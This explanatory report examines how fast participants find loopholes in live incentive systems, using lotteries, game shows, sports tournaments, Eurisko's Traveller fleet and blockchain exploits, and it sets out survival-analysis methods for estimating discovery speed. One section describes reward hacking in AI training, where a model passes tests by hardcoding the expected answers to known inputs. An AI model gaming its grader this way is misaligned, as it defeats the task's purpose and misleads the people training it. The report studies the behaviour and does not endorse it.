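# How quickly adversarial participants find loopholes in live incentive systems

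## What is a loophole in a live incentive system, and when has it been found?

An incentive system is a set of rules that gives participants money, rank, goods or other rewards according to something measured. Examples include sales bonuses, chess ratings, farm subsidies and the scoring programs that train AI models. Designers choose a measure that usually goes along with what they want, but some participants look for ways to collect the reward without serving that purpose. A loophole is a way of collecting the reward that the rules or their implementation permit and the designer did not intend. The time participants take to find one matters to the system's operator, who has about that long to find the flaw first. This report concerns live systems, meaning those with real participants and real rewards, because participants have little reason to search for loopholes in a design on paper.

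Cash WinFall, a $2 Massachusetts state lottery game that ran from September 2004 to January 2012, is a well-recorded example. A handful of betting groups spent about $40 million on it and won an estimated $48 million, according to *Lottery officials knew about Cash WinFall's flaws* (2012). That article, in the student newspaper The Tech, describes a report published in July 2012 by the state's Inspector General, Gregory Sullivan.

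### How the roll-down worked

A player picked six numbers from 1 to 46. Matching all six won the jackpot; matching three, four or five won a smaller cash prize; and matching two won a free ticket. The jackpot started at $500,000 and grew until somebody won it or it reached a cap of about $2 million. If it reached the cap and nobody matched all six numbers, the lottery moved the jackpot money into the smaller cash prizes. This transfer, called a roll-down, happened about every three months.

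In *How to Win the Lottery*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the mathematician Roe (2024) calculated the value of a lottery ticket by multiplying each prize by the chance of winning it and adding the results.

| Numbers matched | Chance | Normal prize | Adds to ticket's value | Roll-down prize | Adds to ticket's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 7 | free ticket | $0.29 | free ticket | $0.29 |
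| 3 | 1 in 47 | $5 | $0.11 | $26.85 | $0.57 |
| 4 | 1 in 800 | $150 | $0.19 | $807.52 | $1.01 |
| 5 | 1 in 39,000 | $4,000 | $0.10 | $22,096 | $0.57 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | $0.69 | | $2.43 |

So a $2 ticket was worth 69 cents in an ordinary week and $2.43 in a roll-down. Counting the free ticket at its full $2 price is generous, but the roll-down ticket was worth $2.14 even without it. The bigger risk for a bettor was that somebody would hit the jackpot, which cancelled the roll-down and left everyone else with 69-cent tickets. Roe puts that chance at about 1 in 7.5 with 1.25 million tickets sold. Weighting the two outcomes gives an expected value of $2.20, and the buyer's own small chance at a $2.4 million jackpot raises it to $2.46.

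Only someone who buys many tickets can expect to come close to an average of this kind. Mark Kon, a Boston University mathematician, calculated that for one roll-down in July 2011, a $10,000 bet carried a significant risk of loss, a $100,000 bet had a 72 percent chance of profit, and a $500,000 bet carried almost no risk. His figures appear in The Tech's *Massachusetts lottery woes* (2011), a reprint of the Boston Globe article that exposed the betting groups.

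### Six moments, and the intervals between them

How fast people found the loophole in Cash WinFall depends on which of six events you measure between: launch, discovery, first use, spread to others, detection by the operator, and repair.

Tickets went on sale on Thursday 9 September 2004, four days before the first drawing, according to a report in The Daily Free Press, a student newspaper. James Harvey found the loophole in January 2005, when he was about to start his last semester at MIT and was comparing lottery games for an independent study project. The Tech's *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'* (2012) says that he needed only a few days to see that a profit was possible. He also went to the lottery's headquarters, where talking to an official who knew how the game worked made him more confident in his conclusion.

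A group of about 50 people first used the loophole on 7 February 2005. They put in $20 each, bought 500 tickets and won roughly $3,000, most of it from one four-number match that paid $2,364. They were somewhat lucky to hold that ticket, but a 1-in-800 chance at $2,364 is worth $2.95, which was more than the price of a ticket even without the other prizes. The four-number prize in Roe's later example is about a third as large. These prizes shrank as more winning tickets shared the pool, so an early finder had good reason to keep the loophole secret.

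The idea spread anyway, and as many as six betting pools formed at MIT that semester. Ying Zhang, a biomedical researcher at Boston University, had found the flaw independently and, according to HuffPost, was already betting heavily on 7 February. Gerald and Marjorie Selbee, retired shopkeepers from Michigan, arrived on 29 August with $120,000. Three groups claimed 1,105 of the 1,605 winning tickets in the lottery's records for one roll-down in May 2011.

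The lottery operator had noticed by July 2005. That month, a store manager in Cambridge phoned headquarters because an MIT student wanted to buy $28,000 worth of tickets, and a dozen stores asked that same week for waivers of their daily sales limit. A compliance officer replied that the purchase was legal. The lottery did not begin to fix the problem for another six years. In July 2011, days after a Globe reporter began asking questions, it suspended seven stores. The article appeared on 31 July, and two days later the state treasurer announced a limit of $5,000 in sales per store per day and said the game would end within a year.

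| Interval | Length | How good are the dates? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to discovery | four to five months | month only, from the finder's own account |
| Discovery to first known use | under six weeks | day known for the use only |
| Launch to first known use | 151 days | both days known |
| First known use to the Selbees' first bet | 203 days | both days known |
| First known use to operator's notice | about five months | month only |
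| Operator's notice to repair | six years | months known at both ends |

The shortest and longest intervals here differ by a factor of more than fifty, and they measure different things. Discovery time, the span from launch until a participant first finds the loophole, was mostly time when nobody suitable was looking. Harvey's work took days, and Selbee's took minutes. In 2003 Selbee read a brochure for Michigan's new game, Winfall, which had the same kind of roll-down, and worked out on the spot that playing it was profitable. In CBS News' *How a retired couple found lottery odds in their favor*, he goes through what he called basic arithmetic: $1,100 of tickets should bring one four-number prize of $1,000 and eighteen three-number prizes of $50, or $1,900 in all.

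This means somebody had been exploiting nearly the same loophole for well over a year before Massachusetts opened its game. Selbee didn't know the game existed until a member of his betting group emailed him about it in June 2005. An operator who copies a design may also copy a flaw that others already understand. In that case, counting from the launch date overstates how long the search took.

The 151 days are also an upper limit, because the lottery did not track winning tickets below $600 and an earlier player with a modest stake could have gone unrecorded. Sources disagree even on better-known dates. The Globe article says Michigan closed its game in 2004, while HuffPost says May 2005. Incomplete records like these affect nearly every attempt to date a discovery.

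The same game had a second loophole, which was exploited much later. In August 2010 the MIT group pushed the jackpot to the cap by itself, which officials had believed no single group could do. It bought 700,000 tickets for $1.4 million when the jackpot was $1.6 million and the lottery had announced no roll-down. With the other big bettors absent, it made about $700,000. This was nearly six years after the game launched, but Sullivan found that the group had been preparing for years, so it discovered the loophole well before using it. Cost probably explains much of the delay, since the first loophole could be tried for $1,000 and this one needed more than a million. Lottery staff quickly noticed the forced roll-down, though they blamed the wrong group, and installed a script to warn them of unusual sales. According to HuffPost, heavy betting by the MIT group and the Selbees triggered another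 unannounced roll-down on 27 December, but Sullivan, who reviewed 44 roll-downs, faulted the lottery's forecast only in the August case.

### What counts as a loophole

Cash WinFall also involved plain rule-breaking. Store owners let the big bettors run the ticket terminals themselves and opened outside business hours for them. These breaches let the groups bet more, but a roll-down ticket was worth more than $2 even without them. As a workable test, a payment comes from a loophole if it would still arrive with every participant obeying the rules. This test can be awkward to apply because people may disagree about whether a rule was broken. Selbee knew that only store staff could operate a terminal, so his betting company, in which the store owners held shares, "hired" him and his wife to do the printing. He thought this satisfied the rule, but the Inspector General counted it as a violation.

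A software bug is a loophole only if someone can profit from it. If a lottery's website showed last week's numbers for an hour, that would be a bug, but not a loophole unless someone could use it to win a prize. People have no financial reason to look for unprofitable bugs, so how long those bugs last is weak evidence of how quickly people find profitable ones.

Ordinary adaptation to a price is harder to separate from loophole use. A casual player who skipped the normal weeks and bought a few tickets in a roll-down also got better value than usual, but the lottery wanted that response and advertised for it. Only the designer's intentions distinguish such a player from a loophole user, and designers seldom record their intentions in enough detail to tell the two apart.

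An optimizer is any person, group or program that searches for actions that score higher on a given measure. Harvey was an optimizer when he compared the returns on different lotteries. An adversarial participant is someone or something that searches for loopholes on purpose, or is selected for using them. Adversarial participants need not be malicious or secretive; Harvey walked into the lottery's offices and asked for its documents. Participants can also be selected for using a loophole when nobody is searching for one. If a company promotes whoever has the best sales figures, it will gradually promote people whose habits happen to inflate the figures, including some who never thought about it.

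The roll-down betting itself is a borderline case, because there is a serious argument that it was not a loophole. The Office of the State Treasurer's *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General* lists among Sullivan's findings that the design had no flaw and "worked as intended". According to passages of the report in the NZ Herald, the whole point of the roll-down was to attract a flood of betting, and the game brought the state nearly $120 million on about $300 million of sales. Small players who bought in an announced roll-down had the same odds per ticket as the syndicates. But when the lottery launched the game, the treasurer of the day said the key was "to attract the casual player", and that aim fits poorly with a few syndicates taking most of the roll-down prizes. It seems better to judge intent by statements from the launch, since an operator that has profited from a surprise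 has good reason to call it planned. On that basis the betting counts as a loophole, though a mild one that the operator came to like. The six years before repair are therefore weak evidence of how long a repair takes. The lottery's main remedy was to stop granting waivers of a sales limit it already had.

The other borderline case is a loophole that nobody used. In 2003 Mohan Srivastava, a statistician in Canada, found a pattern in certain scratch tickets that let him pick winners about 90 percent of the time, and he told the authorities. He later explained that he would have exploited the flaw if it had been worth his time, but buying and sorting tickets in bulk paid too little for someone with a full-time job. The flaw was a loophole because it offered a way to collect that the designer had not intended. It has a discovery date but no date of first use. If Srivastava had lost interest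 and said nothing, the game would have appeared sound in the record.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

These cases illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. In its popular form, the law is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In Massachusetts it applied to the operator as well as the bettors. Managers watched ticket sales, which were supposed to reflect a game that ordinary people enjoyed. When syndicates pushed sales up, managers helped them. The Boston Globe's *Mass. Lottery Officials Helped High Rollers See Windfalls* (2012) describes extra ticket machines for the biggest player and Selbee's recollection that a regional director thanked him for propping up flat sales. Goodhart's law does not predict how soon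 a measure under pressure will drift from its purpose.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning (RL), a way of training AI models in which a program scores the model's attempts and the training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, a model learning to write software receives a task and produces a complete attempt, called a rollout. A grader, often a set of automatic tests, gives the rollout a numerical score, called the reward. After a batch of rollouts, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make the choices in higher-scoring rollouts more probable and those in lower-scoring ones less probable. Each adjustment is a training step, and a run may contain thousands. The algorithm uses only the score, so what the designers meant the score to measure affects training only through the grader.

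Suppose the tests check five known inputs. A model can pass by writing a program that solves the problem, or by writing one that recognises those five inputs and prints the expected answers. Both programs earn full reward. Writing the second is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. This can happen without any plan to cheat, because training selects whatever scores well.

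An invented example shows how quickly this can build. Suppose honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time, cheating attempts always pass, and one rollout in a thousand cheats at the start. If each round of training multiplies the two behaviours in proportion to their average reward, the odds of cheating rise fivefold every round. The share of rollouts that cheat goes from 0.1 percent to 0.5, then 2.4, 11, 38 and 76. Someone reading a hundred rollouts per round would probably see no cheating at the start or after the first round, and would find it in most rollouts after the fifth. Real training usually moves in much smaller steps, but the slow start and sudden rise come from the multiplication. The model also has to produce the cheat at least once, since training cannot reinforce something that never occurs.

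The six moments carry over, with some changes. Launch is the start of training. Discovery and first use often happen together, because the model finds the trick by trying it, although a model that reasons in writing can notice a flaw and not use it. Spread is the rising share of rollouts that use the trick. Notice and repair happen when the people running the training recognise the trick and fix the grader. Researchers who time reward hacking often report its onset, the training step at which it passes a stated threshold such as half of all rollouts. Onset measures spread. In the invented run above, onset comes in the fifth round, although there was a cheating rollout from the beginning.

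## How can discovery speed be estimated from an incomplete record?

Cash WinFall is one data point, with 151 days between launch and the first known use of its loophole. The median time for a few dozen well-known exploits would describe only exploits that became well known. An operator about to launch a system needs a base rate, meaning how often, or how soon, an outcome occurred in a defined class of comparable past cases. That class has to include systems in which no exploit occurred.

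Blockchain finance, where programs on a shared public ledger hold and move money, has records of both kinds. DeFiHackLabs is a public collection of 871 real attacks, each with code that reproduces it. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) uses the 359 on the Ethereum blockchain to test defences. The collection doesn't count similar programs that attackers left alone or failed to break. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (2022) includes a denominator. Attackers had exploited 56 of the 776 services that a public directory listed on two large blockchains, or about 7 percent, by 30 April 2022. This share doesn't measure speed, because the services had been running for different lengths of time.

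### Which way the gaps push the estimate

Leaving out systems where no loophole has been found yet makes discovery look faster than it is. Statisticians call this right truncation, when a case enters the sample only if its event happened before a cut-off date. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March would be in that sample only if they died within about 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within about five.

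Ignoring truncation can cause a large error. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates the mean incubation period of COVID-19 at 3.49 days before correcting for truncation and 4.69 days after. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains that the error gets worse while case numbers are growing exponentially, because most cases are then recent and only the quick ones have finished. Records of exploits in a fast-growing industry have the same problem. If most of its systems are a few months old, most of the recorded exploits will have taken a few months or less to find.

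Even after correction, a list that covers systems for at most two years after launch can show only how exploit times are distributed among systems exploited within two years, not what fraction of all systems those are. Seaman and colleagues show that the same data fit equally well whether that fraction is all of them or one in a thousand.

Undiscovered loopholes bias the estimate in the same direction, since a system may have five loopholes while the record includes only the two easiest to find. Researchers seldom see what the record is missing, but Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power* describes a RAND Corporation study of about 200 software flaws, 40 percent of which were still not public.

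When participants exploit a loophole secretly, the record makes discovery look slower than it was. The first recorded use comes after the actual first use, or, if the loophole never comes to light, the system is counted as having none. The size of this error is mostly guesswork. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security researcher Rescorla mentions an estimate of about a month between an attacker's discovery of a software flaw and its disclosure, but adds that there is no good data.

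Any list that depends on publicity over-represents dramatic cases, which can distort the estimate in either direction. Failures within an hour of launch attract attention, which biases the list towards short times. Huge losses attract attention too, but a system usually needs time to accumulate that much money, so a list of the largest losses misses small thefts from new systems and is biased towards long times. Voluntary reports of drug side effects from doctors and patients have a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies against using those reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

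A list of famous exploits probably makes discovery look faster than it is, since the unexploited systems it omits can far outnumber the exploited ones. In lotteries or sales schemes, discovery could instead look slower than it is, because someone quietly using a loophole looks like a good customer.

The period a researcher studies can also create a false pattern. Rescorla estimated the ages of 1,391 software flaws at discovery, using data mostly from 1997 to 2002. The number of discoveries fell clearly with age, as if the supply of flaws were running out. But a program released in 2000 could not have a five-year-old flaw by 2002, so old flaws were bound to be scarce. When Rescorla instead grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

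### Survival analysis

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a study ends with some patients still alive. They use survival analysis, which includes the incomplete cases instead of discarding them. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) introduces the method with cancer studies. The method also applies to incentive systems if the event being timed is the first known exploit instead of death.

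The survival curve, S(t), gives the probability that a system is still unexploited at time t after launch. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that participants exploit a system that is still unexploited. Either one determines the other. For example, with a constant hazard h, S(t) = e^(−ht), so a hazard of 5 percent a month leaves about 55 percent of systems unexploited after a year.

If a system had not been exploited when observation ended, the record gives only a lower bound on its discovery time. Clark and colleagues call this right censoring. They also describe left censoring, where the event happened at some unknown point before the first check. Cash WinFall's time of 151 days is left-censored because the lottery's records have gaps.

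In an invented example, ten systems launch and participants exploit five of them, at months 1, 2, 2, 5 and 12. The other five are still unexploited when observation ends, at months 3, 8, 20, 24 and 24. The median time to exploitation among the five exploited systems is 2 months. Counting the other five as exploited on their last observed day raises the median to 6.5 months, which is still too short because their real times to exploitation are longer.

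The Kaplan-Meier estimate avoids both mistakes. For each month with an exploit, the previous survival estimate is multiplied by the fraction of at-risk systems that were not exploited. A system is at risk if it was under observation and still unexploited just before that month. In symbols, S_new = S_old × (1 − d/n), where d is the number of exploits that month and n is the number of systems at risk.

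| Month | Systems at risk | Exploits | Fraction that came through | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.44 |

The system that left at month 3 counts in the first two rows and then drops out, so the number at risk falls from seven after month 2 to six at month 5. The median is the first time survival reaches 0.50 or less, which here is month 12, six times the median of the exploited cases alone.

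The median of 12 months is a better estimate than two months, but it is still uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for survival at month 12, calculated with a standard formula, is roughly 0.12 to 0.73. The median also depends on a single event. If the last exploited system had instead dropped out of observation at month 12, survival would have stayed at 0.58 and the median could not have been estimated.

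The example also shows a falling hazard. In the first two months, there were three exploits in 19 system-months of observation, or about 16 percent a month. After that, there were two in 82 system-months, or about 2.4 percent a month. The fragile systems may have been exploited first, leaving the sturdier ones under observation, so the drop doesn't show that any system became safer.

The method assumes that systems leaving observation are as likely to be exploited later as those that stay. This assumption may fail if operators close a system because they noticed something odd. Suppose the system that left at month 3 closed for that reason, and an exploit was already under way. Counting it as an event lowers survival to 0.50 at month 5, so the median drops from twelve months to five. Systems that close for lack of interest cause the opposite error and make discovery look faster than it is,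 because few people would have searched them anyway.

Kaplan-Meier also assumes that exploits are independent, but exploits of copied designs are not. *DeFiScreener* (2026) describes two blockchain tokens, Utopia and FFIST, that shared a flawed function for handing out tokens. Attackers exploited both on the same day, seven hours apart. Counting them as two separate measurements of discovery time would make a sample look more informative than it is.

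The same method works for automated search. *Too much information* applies it to programs that look for solutions to logic formulas, because waiting for every run to finish would have taken too much computation. A run that the researchers stopped early is censored, like a system in which nobody had found a loophole by the end of a study.

### When a class has no exploits yet

When the record contains no exploits, the Kaplan-Meier curve stays at 1.00, but the risk may not be zero. By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n cases, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples above 30 to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

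If each case has probability p of an exploit, the chance of no exploits in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If sixty similar systems each ran for a year without an exploit, the upper bound on the yearly risk is therefore about 5 percent.

That limit assumes that operators notice every exploit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If operators would have noticed only half of all exploits, the sixty systems provide about as much evidence as thirty, and the limit rises to 10 percent.

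This figure is also an upper bound, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be cautious can backfire when they enter later calculations, and recommends using whatever else is known about the risk. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) offers a rough central estimate. After a clean period of length T, it puts the chance of staying clean for a further period t at 1/(1 + t/T). The sixty systems have sixty clean system-years between them, so the estimated risk to one system over the next year is about 1.6 percent.

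Sevilla and Erdil modified an older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, because its answer changes with the unit of time. After ten years without an earthquake, the old rule gives a 67 percent chance of another quiet decade if the decade counts as one trial, but 52 percent if it counts as ten yearly trials. Their version gives 50 percent whatever the unit. It still assumes that events are not extremely rare, so it overstates the risk when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the event-free record is short.

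When a researcher starts the observation period at the first known exploit, that exploit should not count towards the discovery rate, because a period chosen this way was certain to contain it. This mistake is easy to make because people often start keeping records on a class of systems only after a spectacular exploit.

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the period observed. Dan Geer (2015), in *The Denominator*, a column for the computing association USENIX, argues that a day without a major internet attack does not make one less likely. In September 2001 a worm called Nimda spread by five methods and installed a back door on the computers it infected. An older virus, E911, made modems dial the American emergency number repeatedly. Geer argues that anyone who had sent E911 through Nimda's back doors could have shut down emergency lines nationwide by the next morning.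 Such an attack is missing from the record only by luck, because nobody thought of it.

Geer overstates the point somewhat. If the attackers and their targets stay the same, a quiet year is evidence of a lower hazard, but only from those attackers with the money, skill and tools they had. Nobody forced a roll-down in Cash WinFall for nearly six years, but that was poor evidence of whether a group prepared to spend $1.4 million could do it.

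Even a long record without a loophole can be weak evidence about how soon one will be found. Suppose hobbyists have submitted 50 entries a week to a leaderboard for two years without finding a loophole. With 5,200 failed attempts, the rule of three puts the chance of success below about 1 in 1,700 per attempt. Then somebody enters a program that submits 5,000 entries a day. It will match the hobbyists' two years of attempts in about 25 hours, and it may find a loophole even sooner than that rate suggests if its attempts are more likely to succeed than theirs.

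### Which systems count as comparable

Any base rate depends on the class of cases used to calculate it, and most systems belong to several classes. The philosopher Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that, in general, the probability of an event can change depending on how one classifies it.

In *SoK*, for example, attackers had exploited about 7 percent of the 776 blockchain services. The rate was 4.1 percent for services that had had a security audit (23 of 563) and 15.5 percent for those that had not (33 of 213). For a new service without an audit, 15.5 percent looks more relevant than the overall rate. *SoK* concludes that an audit can cut the risk by a factor of four, but teams that pay for audits may also write more careful code, which could explain part of the gap.

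One could narrow the class further, to unaudited lending services with copied code and more than $10 million in deposits. These cases would be more like the new service, but there might be only six of them. No formula settles this trade-off for a single system. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case but can reduce it when someone makes many predictions at once. An insurer covering hundreds of systems can therefore rely on a base rate more than the operator of one system can.

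The class of systems should be based on features visible at launch, such as the size of the reward or who may take part. "Systems with weak rules" is a useless class if people call the rules weak only after somebody has exploited them. The event being timed also needs a definition, because counting only losses above $1 million will produce longer times than counting any loss.

### Months, hours or attempts

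Discovery speed also depends on the denominator used to calculate it. Here are three more hypothetical systems, each of which runs until someone finds its first loophole.

| System | Searchers | Calendar time | Hours of search | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small contest | 10 people, 5 hours a week each | 100 weeks | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Online game | 10,000 players, 5 hours a week each | 2 weeks | 100,000 | 100,000 |
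| Automated search | 10 copies of a program | 1 day | 240 | 1,000,000 |

The automated search is the quickest in calendar time, and the contest is by far the slowest. The order reverses when speed is measured in attempts, which makes the contest's loophole look the easiest to find. The game is the slowest when speed is measured in hours of search.

An operator deciding how soon to have a repair ready needs an estimate in calendar time. Measuring effort is more useful for applying a result to a different group of participants. If a loophole takes about 10,000 attempts to find, a group making 1,000 a day should need about ten days. This calculation works only if the attempts are of similar quality and people do not keep repeating each other's. For James Harvey's discovery in Cash WinFall, a rate based on months since launch would differ greatly from one based on hours of work.

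Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, showed how much this choice can matter in a report on when researchers might build artificial general intelligence, meaning programs able to do virtually any mental task as well as a person. The forecast is now out of date, but the comparison still holds. Given no success by the end of 2020, the foundation estimated the probability of success by 2036. The estimate was 4 percent when it measured effort in calendar years, 8 percent in researcher-years, and 15 percent in computing power. The latter two were higher because the foundation expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing to grow fast, so the years ahead would contain more trials.

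Records usually omit how much effort participants put into searching. Rescorla could not adjust for how hard people had searched each program, because the only available measure of effort was the number of flaws they found, which he was trying to explain. Records of lotteries, contests and markets typically give dates but not hours worked or attempts made, so discovery speed can often be measured only in calendar time. A rate measured this way applies to a new system only if its participants search about as hard, and about as well, as those in the systems it came from.

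## How fast have contests and online game economies been exploited?

Contests are easy to date because broadcasts and matches take place in public on known days. The game show *Press Your Luck* first aired on the American network CBS on 19 September 1983. Contestants answered trivia questions to earn spins on an electronic board, where a light jumped from square to square until the player pressed a button. Most squares held cash or prizes, but some held a cartoon character, the Whammy, which wiped out the player's winnings.

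The CBS game show *Press Your Luck* relied on contestants being unable to predict where a light would move on its board. The light followed only five fixed patterns, and some squares never held a Whammy, the symbol that wiped out a player's winnings. Michael Larson, an Ohio man, worked this out by studying the show at home. When he played on 19 May 1984, he stopped the light on the safe squares dozens of times in a row and won $110,237. CBS executives accused him of cheating, but he had broken no rule and they paid him. The producers then added more patterns.

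Larson made the first known use of the board's patterns 243 days after the show was first broadcast, compared with 151 days for Cash WinFall. He had found the patterns some time earlier, but had to learn them and get onto the show before he could use them. Earlier contestants had faced the same board, but only for the length of a programme.

### Loopholes that wait for the right moment

A football team exploited a scoring rule much faster in 1994. In qualifying matches for that year's Caribbean Cup, the first goal in extra time ended the match and counted as two. On 27 January, Barbados needed to beat Grenada by at least two goals to go through in Grenada's place. Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. A 2–1 win would eliminate Barbados, but a draw would lead to extra time, where one goal would give it the two-goal margin. In the 87th minute, Barbados deliberately put the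 ball into its own net.

Grenada then tried to score an own goal too, because it would still advance if it lost 3–2. For the last few minutes, Barbados had to defend both goals. Barbados scored in extra time and won 4–2 because that goal counted double. Later tournaments that let the first extra-time goal decide a match, such as the 1998 World Cup, counted it as one goal.

The four minutes start at the goal that made the trick useful. Someone on the Barbados team may have thought of it well before kick-off, so the interval is a better measure of how quickly the team used the trick once it could help than of how quickly they found it.

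At the 2012 London Olympics, badminton organisers introduced a group stage before the knockout rounds, and some women's doubles pairs tried to exploit it within four days. Play began on 28 July, and on 31 July two South Korean pairs, one Chinese pair and one Indonesian pair tried to lose their last group matches by serving into the net and hitting shots out. They had already qualified, and losing could give them an easier opponent or delay a match against another pair from their own country. Officials disqualified all four pairs the next day. At the 2016 Olympics, organisers kept the groups but held a second draw for the pairs that finished second, which made it harder to choose an opponent by losing.

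This was partly rule-breaking, because the players' code required them to try to win, but the tournament format created the reward for losing. Deliberate losing is an old trick in group tournaments, and the players had to wait for the last group matches to use it, so the three days reflect the schedule more than time spent looking for a loophole.

Attackers in DARPA's Shredder Challenge also waited until there was something to gain. In 2011 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $50,000 for reassembling shredded documents. A team at the University of California, San Diego let anyone on the internet help move the pieces, so rivals could join too. Its leader, Manuel Cebrian, told Federal News Network during the contest that once the team reached the top five, three or four people attacked together overnight and destroyed most of its progress. The team then planned an invitation-only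 board for its best helpers.

*Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving* (Stefanovitch, Alshamsi and colleagues, 2014) timed the attacks on UC San Diego's team. One spanned 72 minutes, of which only 19 were active sabotage. The team finished sixth, which UC San Diego blamed partly on the sabotage. The team's effort lasted about a month, so we know only that the first attack came within that time. The table below leaves this case out because the sabotage harmed a competitor and was not a direct way of collecting the prize.

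### Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

In 1981 a computer program helped its creator win a contest designed for people. The contest, Trillion Credit Squadron, used the rules of *Traveller*, a science-fiction game from Game Designers' Workshop. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. More than a hundred pages of rules covered armour, engines, fuel, weapons and crews. The battles took little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually won.

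Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had never played the game or watched anyone play it. He used Eurisko, a program he had written to discover new concepts and rules of thumb by experiment. Most of what follows comes from Lenat's account, *EURISKO* (1983).

Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, such as types of weapon and damage, and a starting fleet of twenty large ships with huge guns. Most entrants brought a similar fleet. The game's designers had used linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best choice under constraints, and concluded that about twenty giant ships were best.

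Eurisko then repeated a cycle:

1. It changed the fleet, at first at random, and threw out designs that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and proposed several general rules that would explain the result, such as "more armour is better".
4. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If several survived, it built fleets that each followed one rule and violated the others, and made them fight.
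5. It used the winning rules to guide the next changes.

Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. When this happened, Eurisko kept all three with lower ratings and tried a very different design, in case it was stuck improving a mediocre one.

Eurisko ran overnight on one or more computers, and in the morning Lenat deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the total at about 10,000 battles over several weeks. Lenat credited the win 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko, and thought neither could have won alone, so the case measures how fast a person and a program searched together.

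The resulting fleet had 96 ships. Seventy-five were slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile weapons. In a typical battle, an enemy fleet of twenty large ships destroyed about fifteen of Eurisko's ships in the first exchange and lost five of its own. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

Several of the fleet's advantages came from quirks in how the rules handled damage. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit. Most ships also carried a single laser that was useless as a weapon but absorbed a hit that would otherwise have damaged something important.

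One loophole turned up by accident in a simulation where the last survivor on one side was a small, agile lifeboat that the enemy couldn't hit. The rules allowed damaged ships to withdraw for repair while others held the front line. A fleet with one unhittable ship could therefore withdraw and repair all its other ships, in effect restarting the battle as many times as needed. Eurisko also designed a ship whose only purpose was to destroy such lifeboats, in case an opponent had one.

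Lenat entered the tournament at San Mateo, California, on the 4 July weekend. His second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. In the final he faced another armoured fleet with few large weapons. He explained that he could keep withdrawing and repairing until he was ahead, and this opponent surrendered too.

Lenat's computer files help to date the search. Two of the game concepts he printed have creation times on the afternoon of 4 June 1981, so he and his program had about a month from the start of the search to the win. That month doesn't include any time the rules were on sale before the search began.

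It is less clear how much of the speed came from Eurisko itself. The runner-up had a similar but less extreme fleet. Housman (1982), who ran tournament play, lists problems from the first year of competition in a draft titled *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*. One was that designers were buying single batteries of many weapons just to absorb damage, as Eurisko had done. Housman also wrote that "Rocks", ships built from hollowed-out asteroids, had won tournaments. But Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a much later reconstruction, describes the winners of the other two 1981 tournaments as conventional fleets. Housman was writing at the time, which favours his version, but under either account some human players had found part of what Eurisko found.

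An online post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, suggests that the win had more to do with the game than with Eurisko, and that almost any program that simulated enough battles would have beaten people who did not simulate them. That seems plausible, and it makes the case more relevant to other systems, because simulation that takes little compute is far more widely available than an unusual program. Lenat thought the game suited Eurisko because human players assumed that what works in real warfare would work in the game.

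### A second win under new rules

For 1982, the organisers banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable lifeboat nearly worthless. Housman's draft had proposed the ban, along with giving weightless missiles a mass and ensuring that every ship could be hit. Some games in the first year had run for hundreds of turns without a result.

Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. He said that in 1981 a week would not have been long enough for the program to settle on a winning fleet. But a copy of Housman's draft, dated 4 February 1982, survives in a Stanford computer directory with Lenat's initials. He probably knew the likely direction of the changes five months ahead, but could not be sure which would be adopted. The second search therefore took between a week and five months.

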